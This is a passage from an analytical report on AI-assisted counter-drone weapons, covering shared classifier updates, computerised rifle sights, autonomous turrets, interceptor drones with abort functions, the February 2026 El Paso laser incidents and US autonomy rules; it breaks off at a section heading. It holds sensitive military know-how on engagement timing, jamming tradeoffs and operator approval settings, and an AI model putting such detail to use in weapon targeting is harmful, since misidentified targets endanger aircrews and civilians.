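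An update can also make a crew's experience misleading. A crew on a six-month rotation could train on one version of the software and stand watch with another. Suppose operators have learned that most false alarms on the eastern side of the base come from birds over a lake. An update stops most of these alarms, but the classifier now sometimes labels a slow drone as a bird. The drop in false alarms looks like an improvement, and the operators may not notice the missed drones until one reaches the base.

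Testers face the same problem. Ross wants one system's results in Nevada to be comparable with another's in Lithuania, which is possible only if testers record the software version. A result from March is weak evidence of how an October version will perform if that version ranks threats differently.

The task force could run each new version on stored tracks before release and tell crews which labels or recommendations had changed. Commanders could also have the option to keep the old version until their crews had practised with the new one. But a two-week delay could leave a known weakness unfixed while the enemy changed tactics several times. It might be sensible to release new drone signatures within hours but hold changes to thresholds or rankings for longer, because those affect what the operator has to check.

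### One mistake at many bases

Shared software can also spread errors. Suppose that each of 100 bases has a one in ten chance of using a classifier that can't recognise a new type of drone. About ten bases will miss the drone if their classifiers are unrelated, but if they all share one classifier, there is a 10% chance that all 100 will miss it and a 90% chance that none will. The average number of bases that miss it is the same, but with a shared classifier, an enemy who finds the weakness at one base can exploit it at all of them. A shared classifier is also easier to repair, because a single update can fix every base. Lattice may carry less risk of shared errors if the connected sensors use different classifiers.

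A person's mistake can spread in the same way. Anduril's *Override entity components* explains that when a user overrides a track's disposition, Lattice sends the new value to every connected node. Anduril treats an override as a statement that the user is certain. If two nodes change the same field at once, Lattice keeps the last change and doesn't distribute the full history of earlier ones.

Suppose an operator at one base recognises a survey drone and correctly marks it friendly. A moment later, an operator at another base, who has only a radar track, marks it suspect. The second label replaces the first on every screen, although the first operator had better evidence. Other crews might never learn that the operators disagreed. FAAD C2 posed the same danger because it also passed labels between bases, but a national network would spread a wrong label further.

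For accountability, each base would need to keep its own record of every change, including those that other users replaced, because an inquiry could not determine who had been right just from knowing who made the last change. JIATF 401 is temporary, which makes it harder to assign responsibility for the shared settings. When the task force closes, another body will have to decide who may change a setting that affects every base, and answer for the result.

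### An Air Force tool for finding patterns

A smaller Air Force project uses AI for decisions that can take hours or days. The Air Force expanded its contract with Base Operations, a start-up in Washington, by up to $2 million through early 2028, according to *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 4 December 2026). The company's prototype compares drone sightings between bases and over time to find similar or repeated flight patterns. It recommends either examining a sighting more closely or setting it aside, and explains why.

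According to Cory Siskind, the company's founder, service members still log sightings in spreadsheets and turn them into slides for their commanders every day. In an earlier process, they sent their data to an agency and waited two months for a presentation that was out of date when it arrived. Siskind says people who see the prototype want to use it immediately, but the article includes no measurements of its accuracy or the time it saves.

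People can check this kind of advice much more thoroughly than a recommendation to fire. An analyst can open the flight records, read the reasons and ask a colleague. Siskind cites Northern Command's commander as saying that military installations have one or two incursions a day. At that rate, a small team could re-examine every sighting the software had set aside and catch the errors that produce no alert.

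Checking whether the software was right about the pilots would be harder. Air Mobility Command, the Air Force's transport arm, wants to know whether each one is "careless, clueless, or criminal". A flight path can suggest a pilot's intent but not prove it. When nobody finds the pilot, there is no confirmed answer to test the software against, and the most skilful intruders may be missing from its examples.

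## Rifle sights, gun turrets and interceptor drones that aim by machine

The operator of a weapon that aims by machine may have only a few seconds to decide, while an analyst can spend a day on a suspicious flight pattern. A soldier using a computerised rifle sight makes the last decision a moment before the shot. A gun turret's operator makes it when approving a burst, or earlier if nobody has to approve one. An interceptor drone's operator can make it more than a minute before the hit, and the situation may change in that time.

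### A rifle sight that times the shot

SMASH, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, is a computerised sight for an ordinary rifle. According to Wasserbly, a reporter for the defence publisher Janes, the software finds a possible target in the sight's field of view and draws a box around it, and the soldier locks on with a switch on the rifle. The soldier pulls and holds the trigger, but the rifle fires only when it is aimed so that the bullet will hit, allowing for the target's movement.

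The Pentagon's counter-drone office chose SMASH in June 2020. According to Smart Shooter, quoted in Janes (2022), it was the only weapon the office selected that let soldiers on foot shoot drones down. By October 2023 the company put its US sales "in the hundreds". The British Army has ordered 500 and began by giving one to each platoon in 16 Air Assault Brigade, as Janes reports. Smart Shooter advertises "one shot – one hit" but gives no hit rate from combat to support this. Janes attributes the targeting to "image processing", which may or may not include machine learning, since a program can follow a moving shape without having learned what a drone looks like.

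The soldier decides which object to shoot at and whether it is hostile, and the computer only times the shot. The soldier watches the target until the rifle fires and can presumably still release the trigger, so a person keeps control almost until the shot.

The timing of the shot can still matter. If the soldier holds the trigger for two seconds while a quadcopter crosses at 20 metres a second, the drone moves 40 metres and may end up in front of a house. Smart Shooter writes that the computer picks "the optimum moment to fire", but its descriptions mention only the chance of a hit, so the soldier has to watch what lies behind the target.

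The company used that phrase in an article about shooting criminals who hide behind hostages. The sight can be aimed at people, so restricting it to drones depends on orders and training.

### Turrets that need one button, or none

A turret points the gun by itself, so the operator can be somewhere else. Ukraine's Khyzhak ("Predator") finds drones, follows them and calculates where to aim. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, announced it on 9 May 2026, according to UNITED24 Media. It is meant for drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so cannot be jammed. The operator confirms each engagement by pressing one button, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*. The ministry doesn't report how many drones the turret has shot down.

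Sky Sentinel is a larger Ukrainian turret with a heavy machine gun, built to stop Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Kabachynskyi reports in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones* that one prototype shot down four Shaheds in combat. Each turret costs about $150,000, and a city would need 10 to 30. Given radar data, the turret finds the target, follows it and fires "all on its own". The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) also says the turret engages targets autonomously, and lists short range and bad weather among its limits.

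Those accounts describe what the turret can do, but Ukrainian forces may use it more cautiously. After a Russian attack with 729 drones and missiles in 2026, a regional official named Kalashnyk credited "automated remote-controlled turrets" with some of the kills in Kyiv Oblast, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys newest automated remote-controlled turrets in Kyiv Oblast*. Remote control suggests that an operator was connected to the turrets, but it doesn't show whether the operator approved every burst or only watched.

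Accounts of the American Bullfrog turret also disagree on whether a human must approve firing. Mathews (2025) writes that the turret identifies drones and aims a machine gun at them so that a human can shoot, and TechSpot reports that an operator must approve firing. But Janes calls the turret "fully autonomous" with a human on the loop, which would mean that it fires unless someone stops it. Both descriptions could be right if the operator's role depends on a setting. In that case, a commander could change that role without changing the weapon, and an inquiry would need to know which setting was in use. US rules on autonomous weapons, which have an exception for defence, would determine whether the more autonomous setting needed senior review.

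Bullfrog is at an earlier stage than the Ukrainian turrets. US Special Operations Command ordered some for boats in 2025 (Defense One, *SOCOM to get robotic anti-drone turret for maritime platforms*, 2025). In July 2026 the Marine Corps chose it for L-MADIS, a light air-defence vehicle, under a prototype contract that TechSpot values at $6.2 million. The published results come from the manufacturer, Allen Control Systems. The company says that in a US Army demonstration Bullfrog "autonomously identified and neutralized" seven drones, and more than 40 soldiers qualified to use it in under 30 minutes (Defense and Munitions).

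Half an hour of training may be enough to learn the controls, but not which friendly aircraft use the area or how the software tends to fail. Patriot crews in 2003 had much more training than that.

An operator who approves each burst has to decide while the drone is within range of the gun. If that range is one kilometre, a Shahed flying straight at the turret at 200 kilometres an hour crosses it in 18 seconds. Russia's newer jet-powered versions can reach 600 kilometres an hour and would cross it in six. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews can fall from about a minute to as little as six seconds. In six seconds, an operator can press a button and perhaps notice that the target on the screen is a helicopter, but can't call another unit to ask whose aircraft it is.

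### Interceptor drones and the power to abort

Interceptor drones fly into their targets or explode beside them. Until recently a pilot steered them all the way, which is hard. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, two American soldiers, Bower and Martire (2026), describe taking a Ukrainian course on the P1-SUN, an interceptor that costs about $1,000. Nearly half the class failed the flying test they had to pass before the course began.

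SkyFall, the Ukrainian company that makes the P1-SUN, has added software that handles the final approach and was trained on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, relays a New York Times account of a demonstration in which the software found a decoy before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, ordered the interceptor to follow it, let go of the controls and finally pressed the button for the strike.

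SkyFall says its interceptors have made dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November 2025, out of thousands of interceptions overall. At least in SkyFall's case, human pilots have carried out most interceptions without AI assistance. Ukraine's Air Force has said that interceptor drones bring down one in three Russian drones (Ukrainska Pravda's *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (2026)), but that figure is not evidence of how well automatic guidance performs.

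A system from another Ukrainian company, MaXon, puts the human decision earlier. The operator follows targets on a screen, selects one and orders the engagement. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it and strikes, according to *Next-generation interceptors* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Ukrainian forces used the system against Shaheds in Kharkiv Oblast in June 2026. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes the operator's part as a single click. DroneXL mentions two buttons and a "final strike order", which could mean that the operator can decide again when the interceptor is near the target.

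When the operator decides affects how much they know about the target. The P1-SUN pilot has seen the target on camera before ordering the strike. An operator who clicks once before launch may have only a radar track, and the software makes the first visual check after the operator has decided. The ministry's statement that the system automates 95% of the process doesn't show how much judgement is left to the operator, because choosing the target may be a small share of the steps but require most of the judgement.

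An interceptor's flight leaves time to discover errors. Merops, an American system, launches an interceptor that flies at up to 280 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it and an oncoming drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour approach each other at 133 metres a second, so they meet after 75 seconds if they start ten kilometres apart. In that time, another base might report that the target is one of its own aircraft. If automatic guidance takes over for the last 500 metres of a head-on approach, the operator has less than four seconds from then to call off the attack. In a chase from behind, the gap closes at only 22 metres a second, which leaves more than 20 seconds.

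These seconds are useful only if the operator can still call off the interceptor. The US Army has tested an interceptor called IonStrike. If its target turns out to be friendly, the operator can abort or redirect it to another target, according to Andargachew (2026), in *Army Air Defenders assess IonStrike interceptors to support Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative*. Andargachew describes traditional interceptors as "fire-and-forget". The Army still planned to assess IonStrike's abort function in the summer of 2026, so this describes the design more than proven performance.

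Merops can lock on to a target's radio signals or heat, or follow radar guidance (Army Times, 2026). According to the Wikipedia article *Merops (weapon)*, an operator can control the interceptor, or it can home in by itself when radio and satellite links are jammed or unavailable. If so, an operator who loses the link can no longer abort the interception. These accounts don't cover what the interceptor does if it loses the link before locking on.

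A designer could make the interceptor break off whenever it loses contact, but it would then fail against drones that carry jammers. Russian manufacturers have begun fitting jammers to attack drones to defeat Ukraine's cheaper interceptors, according to Euromaidan Press. If the interceptor carried on when jammed, though, no one could call it off a friendly aircraft. This choice is an engagement limit that a commander should set before launch. It might be reasonable to let the interceptor continue over empty countryside but not near an airfield.

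The US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, at about $15,000 each, and sent 10,000 to the Middle East. Altman (2026), in *Cheap Interceptor Drones Proven In Ukraine Protected U.S. Troops Against Iranian Shaheds*, reports that Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll praised the interceptors but did not say how often troops had used them or how many Shaheds they had shot down. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Deploys Merops Drone Interceptor System to Counter Iranian Shahed Threat* cites interception rates "as high as 95 percent", but the usual rate may be well below that. Each four-person crew includes a commander and a pilot and trains for about two weeks.

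More is known publicly about the faults of Bumblebee, a quadcopter from the same manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy. US forces took the first version to the war with Iran, mainly for scouting and ground attack. In July 2026 Army Rangers tested a second version built to hit other drones. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) reports that one interceptor locked on to its target and then lost it, and that a handful missed before hitting on a later attempt. The software had more difficulty recognising drones against trees than against the sky. A senior soldier on the task force said the technology had improved markedly but was "definitely not there yet".

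If the software loses the target and searches again, it may find a different object from the one the operator chose, so losing the target can affect control as well as accuracy. According to Hawley, this happened in 2003, when a Patriot missile launched at a target that did not exist found an F/A-18 instead. Designers could require the operator to confirm any new lock, provided the link still worked.

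An interceptor that explodes destroys its stored data. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that weapons working without a data link may leave no video or operator logs. The ground station could at least keep the radar track, the operator's order and the last image before contact ended.

### Approval during a mass attack

Ukrainian officials say that a person makes the final decision. Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, has denied that the country is developing fully autonomous weapons (Euromaidan Press). He told AP that the aim was to be efficient, not to reach "100% autonomy".

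Reports differ on what Ukraine's rules prohibit. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine bans the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's announcement of interceptors that identify and strike drones by themselves. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which fits the announcement better. It also says officials were discussing with companies how to relax the rules. Both outlets report a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that ten drones killed Russian soldiers in 2024 without human oversight, which Kyiv has not confirmed.

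Large attacks make it harder for people to approve each shot, though the problem is smaller than the totals imply. If the 729 drones and missiles in the attack on Kyiv Oblast and other regions had arrived evenly over eight hours, there would have been one every 40 seconds for the whole country. Many crews sharing that work could approve each shot. Approval is harder when 20 drones reach one town together, or when a jet-powered drone leaves a crew only six seconds to respond. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports that a third of the jet-powered drones evaded interception in October 2026. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had earlier put the interception rate for Shaheds in general at 91%, up from 83% (Janes).

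A shortage of people adds to the pressure for greater autonomy. The Air Force has called staffing its biggest challenge with interceptor drones. Each pilot now handles one interception at a time, and more autonomy would let a pilot oversee several.

Commanders can relieve the pressure by approving a zone or a period instead of a target. A commander might authorize a turret to fire, from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m., at anything in a certain block of air that its software labels a Shahed. The last human decision could then be made as much as two hours before a shot, and its quality would depend on the airspace plan and the classifier. Older air defences already allow something similar under "weapons free" orders.

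There is some evidence that Ukraine is moving toward approving zones or periods instead of individual targets. Kabachynskyi writes that any drone or missile approaching a Ukrainian city "automatically becomes a target" for Sky Sentinel, which amounts to approving a zone. SkyFall says it is testing interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects an attack. But in the ministry's accounts of Khyzhak and the MaXon system, an operator still approves each target, and no official source announces a change to zones or periods. Automation has clearly moved the human decision earlier in some engagements, but it is unknown whether Ukrainian commanders have stopped requiring a human decision for each target.

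Ukraine has also given its human fighter pilots more authority. They may now leave a planned mission to attack a priority target, such as a Russian radar, without central approval, according to a New York Times report cited by Breaking Defense (2026). The pilot can still look at the target and explain the choice afterwards.

### If the target is only a machine

Some might argue that these systems don't need strict control, because a drone has no crew and a Shahed that gets through may kill a family. On this view, if a turret destroys a friendly quadcopter by mistake, its owner can buy another.

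This argument can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 tracks enter the turrets' zones in a year, and 20 of them are friendly crewed aircraft that have strayed from their routes. If the software mistakes 2% of such aircraft for drones, turrets firing automatically would engage one about every two and a half years. If waiting for approval let through an extra 1% of the attacking drones, that would be about 100 more each year. A commander could reasonably conclude that requiring approval would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

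The conclusion depends on the 20 stray aircraft, a number that could be much higher in Ukraine, where crewed aircraft also hunt drones. Ukrainian helicopters shot down 379 attack drones in a little over a month in spring 2026, according to the country's top commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi (UNITED24 Media). A converted An-28, a small propeller-driven transport plane, has shot down more than 150 and can now launch P1-SUN interceptors (SOFX). F-16 pilots have to fly close to a small drone to see it well enough to aim (Breaking Defense). These aircraft are therefore often near the drones that turrets and interceptors target. A helicopter's engines are also hotter than a Shahed's, which could attract a heat-seeking interceptor. None of these accounts mentions an interceptor hitting a crewed aircraft, but Bower and Martire list identifying friendly forces among the hardest problems for interceptor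 crews.

Bullets endanger people on the ground even when the software has identified the drone correctly. The Pulitzer Center's *Killzone Donbas* (December 2025) described a Ukrainian gunner who fired about 50 rounds at one drone, then asked the sergeant what type it was. Machine aiming should reduce the number of rounds that miss, and SMASH may need only one or two rounds. A turret with an M240 machine gun fires about 28 rounds in two seconds, and any that miss fall to the ground. Kabachynskyi adds that one millimetre of slack in a turret's mechanism can throw the aim off by dozens of metres. The operator can't see that fault, so whoever maintains the gun bears some of the responsibility.

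Debris is harder to avoid, because a successful shot can bring a Shahed and its unexploded warhead down on a street. The drone in the Pulitzer Center's account glided into a ploughed field, the safest place for it to land. An operator with six seconds to act could not wait for a drone to pass a village, as one with a minute to spare could. Commanders can do more beforehand by siting turrets outside built-up areas and setting directions in which the guns will not fire. Interceptors have an advantage here because they can meet a drone several kilometres from the city.

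Jules Hurst, in an article collected by Modern War Institute, proposes that software that identifies objects should run unsupervised only if a mistake would do little harm compared with the benefit, if the harm is reversible, or if an operator can limit the risk through control measures. An interceptor over closed airspace and empty fields could pass this test. So could a turret whose commander has cleared the sky of helicopters for an hour and blocked fire towards houses. The turret would fail if a helicopter joined the hunt for drones and nobody told the crew, even though the intended target was still a drone.

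## The El Paso laser incidents of February 2026

In February 2026, American crews in Texas twice used a military laser against the wrong object. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, fired at what it thought was a Mexican drug cartel's drone, but the object was reportedly a party balloon. About two weeks later, soldiers shot down a CBP drone, reportedly because CBP had not told them it was flying there. No public source attributes either mistake to machine learning. People seem to have made every decision, but they worked for different agencies, so it is hard to say who should answer for the results.

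### The first firing and the closure of El Paso's airspace

The Pentagon lent the laser to CBP in January 2026 to help it fight drug smuggling, according to Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and manages US airspace, was still assessing whether the weapon could endanger aircraft. A laser beam that misses its target keeps going, and a drone expert quoted in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) listed blinding pilots among the risks. The FAA and the Pentagon planned to discuss the problem on 20 February, according to Crellin's *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing* (2026).

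Before that meeting, CBP used the laser near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso's airport. The New York Times dated the balloon shootdown to 9 February. In internal FAA emails seen by the newspaper, an agency lawyer repeatedly warned Pentagon and CBP officials that the FAA would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated tests stopped. The Pentagon replied that the tests would continue.

Late on 10 February, the FAA closed the airspace within ten miles of El Paso for a planned ten days, citing only "special security reasons". It reopened the airspace the next morning, after nearly eight hours. By then, airlines had cancelled seven arrivals and seven departures, as Kim, Finley and colleagues report in *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (2026). Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. A city councillor estimated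 that the full ten days could have cost El Paso $40 million to $50 million or more.

Nobody reported any harm from the laser itself. The disruption came from the closure, which a correct identification might not have prevented. The FAA objected to the use of an unassessed laser near an airport, and that objection would have applied equally if the target had been a cartel drone.

### Conflicting accounts

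Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, said that the FAA and the military had "acted swiftly to address a cartel drone incursion". An administration official told reporters that the military had disabled cartel drones, but gave no evidence. According to another official, cited in NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), CBP had shot down what it believed was a cartel drone, but the object now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon.

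Reports also disagree on whether the laser hit anything. NPR and ABC News cite officials who said it brought an object down. Two weeks later, Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) stated that the first firing "did not hit a target". There may have been more than one firing. Trevithick's *This Is The LOCUST Laser That Reportedly Prompted Closing El Paso’s Airspace* (2026) recounts a CBS News report in which several sources described one downed balloon, while an official said at least one cartel drone had also been disabled. Outsiders can't reconcile these accounts without a public list of that week's firings.

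Early reports disagreed on who had used the laser and when. Jeans and Stone of Reuters wrote that the Army had deployed it on Wednesday, 11 February, but according to most later accounts, CBP fired it earlier that week. An early Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) described a planned Pentagon test and said it was unclear whether anyone had used the weapon. An industry official briefed by the FAA told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the problem was military drones flying near the airport, outside normal flight paths and without the FAA's knowledge.

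Officials have not explained why they first spoke of an incursion. They may have repeated CBP's original identification before learning it was wrong, or they may have meant the separate cartel drone the CBS source described. They may also have wanted to avoid discussing a dispute between agencies. An incursion alone would hardly explain a ten-day closure, because the military counts more than 1,000 drone incursions a month at the southern border.

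It is also unclear who knew about the closure beforehand. CNN reported that the FAA acted without first telling the White House. This is compatible with the emails seen by The New York Times, since the FAA had sent its warnings to the Pentagon and CBP.

### The second firing

On 25 February, the military used the same type of laser to shoot down a small drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. Altman and Newdick report in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (2026) that the drone belonged to CBP. In a joint statement the next day, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA called it a "seemingly threatening" drone inside military airspace. They said the engagement took place far from populated areas, with no commercial aircraft nearby.

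The FAA extended an existing flight restriction around Fort Hancock, barring most aircraft below 18,000 feet until 24 June. This time it allowed medical and rescue flights that coordinated with air traffic control. The restriction did not affect commercial flights.

According to Flying's summary of a New York Times story, a preliminary Pentagon report found that CBP had not told the military about the flight, so the military treated the drone as unknown. That explains only part of the mistake, because an unknown drone is not necessarily hostile, so someone must have judged that this one looked threatening. The published accounts do not describe what the drone did to seem threatening, how long the soldiers watched it, or whether anyone tried to call CBP before firing.

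### What the laser's software does

The weapon in both incidents was the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser (AMP-HEL), according to C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026). It is a 20-kilowatt, vehicle-mounted version of LOCUST, a laser system made by the American company AV. Radars and radio receivers can point the system towards a possible target, and its ordinary and infrared cameras then find and follow it. The beam must stay on one spot long enough to burn through the drone, so the software has to track the target steadily.

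The operator aims with a video-game controller while watching high-definition video overlaid with tracking information. AV's datasheet *LOCUST Directed Energy Counter-UAS System* (2025) says "advanced AI" helps track, identify and engage targets. A second AV datasheet, *LOCUST Target Acquisition and Tracking System* (2025), also advertises AI in general terms. Neither describes a classifier, its training examples or a confidence score, or mentions the Texas incidents. The lasers may therefore have used machine learning, but there is no public evidence that software labelled the balloon a drone or CBP's drone a threat.

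If the reports are right, the crew near El Paso misclassified a balloon as a drone, an error that better software might have prevented. A balloon drifts with the wind and has no rotors to produce a drone's micro-Doppler pattern. The camera might also have shown that it was a balloon, depending on the distance and the light. The crew had good reason to expect drones, since a Homeland Security official told Congress that sensors detected about 148 a day within 500 metres of the border. That expectation could have made a balloon easier to mistake for a drone.

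The error at Fort Hancock was in identification. The label "drone" would have been correct, but to avoid the shootdown, the soldiers needed to know that CBP was flying there, and training data could not have provided that information.

The laser also runs automatic checks whenever the operator presses the fire button. Aaron Westman, an AV executive quoted by C4ISRNET, listed some of them:

- whether the laser points away from protected zones
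- whether its internal systems are working safely
- whether it has locked on to a target
- whether the safety switches are engaged
- whether the software's own safety checks have passed

The laser does not fire if any of the five checks fails, but the checks only cover whether the weapon can fire safely, not whether the target is hostile. The system can presumably lock on to a balloon or a friendly drone as well as an enemy drone. A crew could mistake the weapon's readiness to fire for confirmation that the target is hostile, though no account suggests that either crew did.

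### Who had authority over what

The Army owned the weapon in both cases, but other responsibilities shifted between agencies.

| | El Paso | Fort Hancock |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the laser | US Army | US Army |
| Operator | CBP, in most accounts | US military |
| Who permitted its use | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to ABC News | The military, under its own counter-drone powers; published accounts name no individual |
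| Owner of the target | Unknown | CBP |
| Whom the military had to consult | FAA | FAA |
| Who restricted the airspace | FAA | FAA |

Two laws explain much of this division, as Altman describes in *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example* (2026). Section 130i allows the military to stop drones that threaten its installations and missions in the United States, but gives it no general power to police the skies. Section 124n allows the Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, to protect certain facilities and assets. Altman writes that the limits on the military were a large reason for CBP's involvement. The Army could provide the laser, and CBP could use it in some situations where soldiers could not.

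The FAA's role was the most disputed issue. On 26 February Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators that 14 months of coordination had preceded the El Paso incident and that the military did not need the FAA's approval. Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) answered in a letter that section 130i also requires the Pentagon and the FAA to assess the risk to the airspace before the military uses its powers. According to the FAA, the Pentagon had not supplied the data for that assessment.

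Both positions could be legally correct, because a duty to consult the FAA does not give it a veto. The FAA could not order CBP or the Army to stop firing, so it used the strongest measure it had, its authority over the airspace, to keep aircraft away from the laser.

This arrangement gave each agency a partial defence. After the El Paso incident, CBP could point out that the Pentagon had lent it the laser and approved its use. The Pentagon could reply that CBP had chosen the target, and the FAA could say that it had closed the airspace because it lacked safety data. After the Fort Hancock incident, the soldiers could object that nobody had told them about the drone, while CBP could ask why they had fired before finding out whose it was.

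None of these defences depends on a machine. The people involved are identifiable, at least to their employers, so this is not strictly a responsibility gap. But no single agency had to explain the whole chain of decisions. After the 2003 Tornado shootdown, by contrast, one British board examined the crew, the aircraft, the software and the orders, and could weigh them against each other.

In December 2025, Congress extended counter-drone powers to state and local agencies whose staff have the necessary training. More agencies are therefore likely to stop drones, and each crew will need to know which drones other agencies are flying.

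### Questions from Congress

The criticism came from both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked for a classified briefing and later said that coordination "fell far below what should have happened". A closed-door briefing by administration officials in early March did little to reassure senators, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). Three senior House Democrats complained that the White House had bypassed a bipartisan bill to train counter-drone operators and improve communication between the agencies.

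Officials disagreed about what had gone wrong. Duffy said closing El Paso's airspace was not a mistake and poor communication had not caused the problem. But according to Duckworth, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a closed briefing that the El Paso operation "was not well coordinated". Duffy's deputy, Steve Bradbury, also said better coordination was needed (Reuters, 2026).

On 13 March, Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the Departments of Defense, Transportation and Homeland Security for a joint investigation. Inspectors general work inside their departments but have some independence from the officials they examine. She asked them to review the decisions behind both laser firings and both closures, the agencies' compliance with the law, the danger to aircraft and whether disciplinary action was warranted. A joint inquiry could trace events across all three departments, as the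 British board had done within one ministry.

The letter did not specifically ask how either crew had identified its target, though a review of the decisions could cover that. It noted that the administration had called the incidents classified, and it asked the inspectors general to look for unnecessary secrecy. It is unclear whether they opened an investigation. The FAA's later announcement about the laser mentions no inquiry or discipline.

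### Safety tests and the laser's return

The agencies addressed the danger to aircraft more quickly. *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico* (Ding, 2026) reports that they agreed in early March to test the laser together. On 7 and 8 March, they fired it for up to eight seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 at White Sands Missile Range. According to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF 401, the fuselage was at the laser's maximum effective range and suffered no structural damage.

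The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to see whether the laser would still fire, and it shut itself off when it detected the aircraft's signals. At one point it shut down unexpectedly, and the testers worked out that it had detected an unrelated aeroplane approaching an airport in Albuquerque. Colonel Scott McLellan, the task force's deputy director, told DefenseScoop that "you almost have to force it to fire".

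On 10 April, the FAA (2026) announced that the system did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". The FAA and the Pentagon also signed a safety agreement but did not release the text. The tests are good evidence about damage to an airliner's fuselage, but the published accounts do not describe any test of the danger to pilots' eyes, a concern experts had raised in February.

The tests also did little to address the two mistakes. A balloon transmits no signal, and many small drones carry no transponder, so a shut-off that responds to aircraft signals would not protect them. According to C4ISRNET, the April agreement did not appear to settle who has the final say over a laser engagement when the authority of the military, CBP and the FAA overlaps.

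The laser was back in use by late August. Joint Task Force-Southern Border, the military command at the border, used it to disable three drones in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 and 26 August, according to Corpi's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026). Military officials later said the laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that the number of drones probing the border had fallen by three-quarters, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026).

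When soldiers operate the Army's own laser, fewer agencies share responsibility for a shot than in the first incident. But Fort Hancock had the same arrangement, so it does not prevent identification errors. The count of 11 downed drones is evidence that the laser works, but it does not show how the crews determined whose drones they were. The 75% fall in less than two weeks could mean that the laser deterred smugglers, or that they had moved or paused their flights.

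### The agreement of 9 November

On 9 November 2026, the Departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Justice and Energy announced a broader agreement on counter-drone systems. It is separate from the Pentagon's counter-drone memoranda of September and November. Vincent reports in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) that the departments did not publish the agreement's text and that the Pentagon declined to add to the press release.

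According to the release published by Newsroom America, *Five Federal Agencies Sign Counter-Drone Agreement Led by White House Task Force* (2026), the FAA must quickly review proposed systems and assess their safety risks. It must check that safety procedures and plans for keeping aircraft clear are adequate. If it finds unsafe conditions, it must provide the technical data and recommend ways to reduce the risk. It can also impose its own protective measures, including airspace restrictions. The other departments are to work with the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates civilian radio use, when they develop systems. They will also collaborate on technical requirements, field tests and data sharing.

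This could prevent another closure like the one in El Paso, because it commits the agencies to a safety review when they introduce new systems. However, the release does not describe any FAA power to forbid a deployment. If the FAA and another department still disagreed after a review, the FAA could restrict the airspace, as it did in February. The unpublished text may include a way to settle such disputes.

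The published terms address hazards to aircraft and navigation equipment but do not mention identification errors. They do not require CBP to tell soldiers where it is flying, nor do they require a crew to contact other agencies before firing at an unknown drone. The promised data sharing might cover CBP's flights, but the announcement does not specify which data the agencies will share or how quickly.

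The soldiers at Fort Hancock needed information from CBP, and permission to share data was not the main obstacle. Under guidance that JIATF 401 announced in January 2026, the Pentagon could already share its own drone tracks and sensor data with Homeland Security. A shared display such as Lattice could show CBP's drones as friendly on the soldiers' screens if CBP entered its flights and the laser crew had access to the display.

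## US rules on autonomous weapons and their exception for defence

People appear to have chosen both of the laser's targets in Texas. American forces must follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, when they develop or use weapons that can choose their own targets. The directive does not generally require a person to approve each engagement, and it exempts many automatic defences from its strictest review. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave base commanders more freedom to stop drones in December 2025, and the following autumn he pressed officials to approve equipment faster.

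### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

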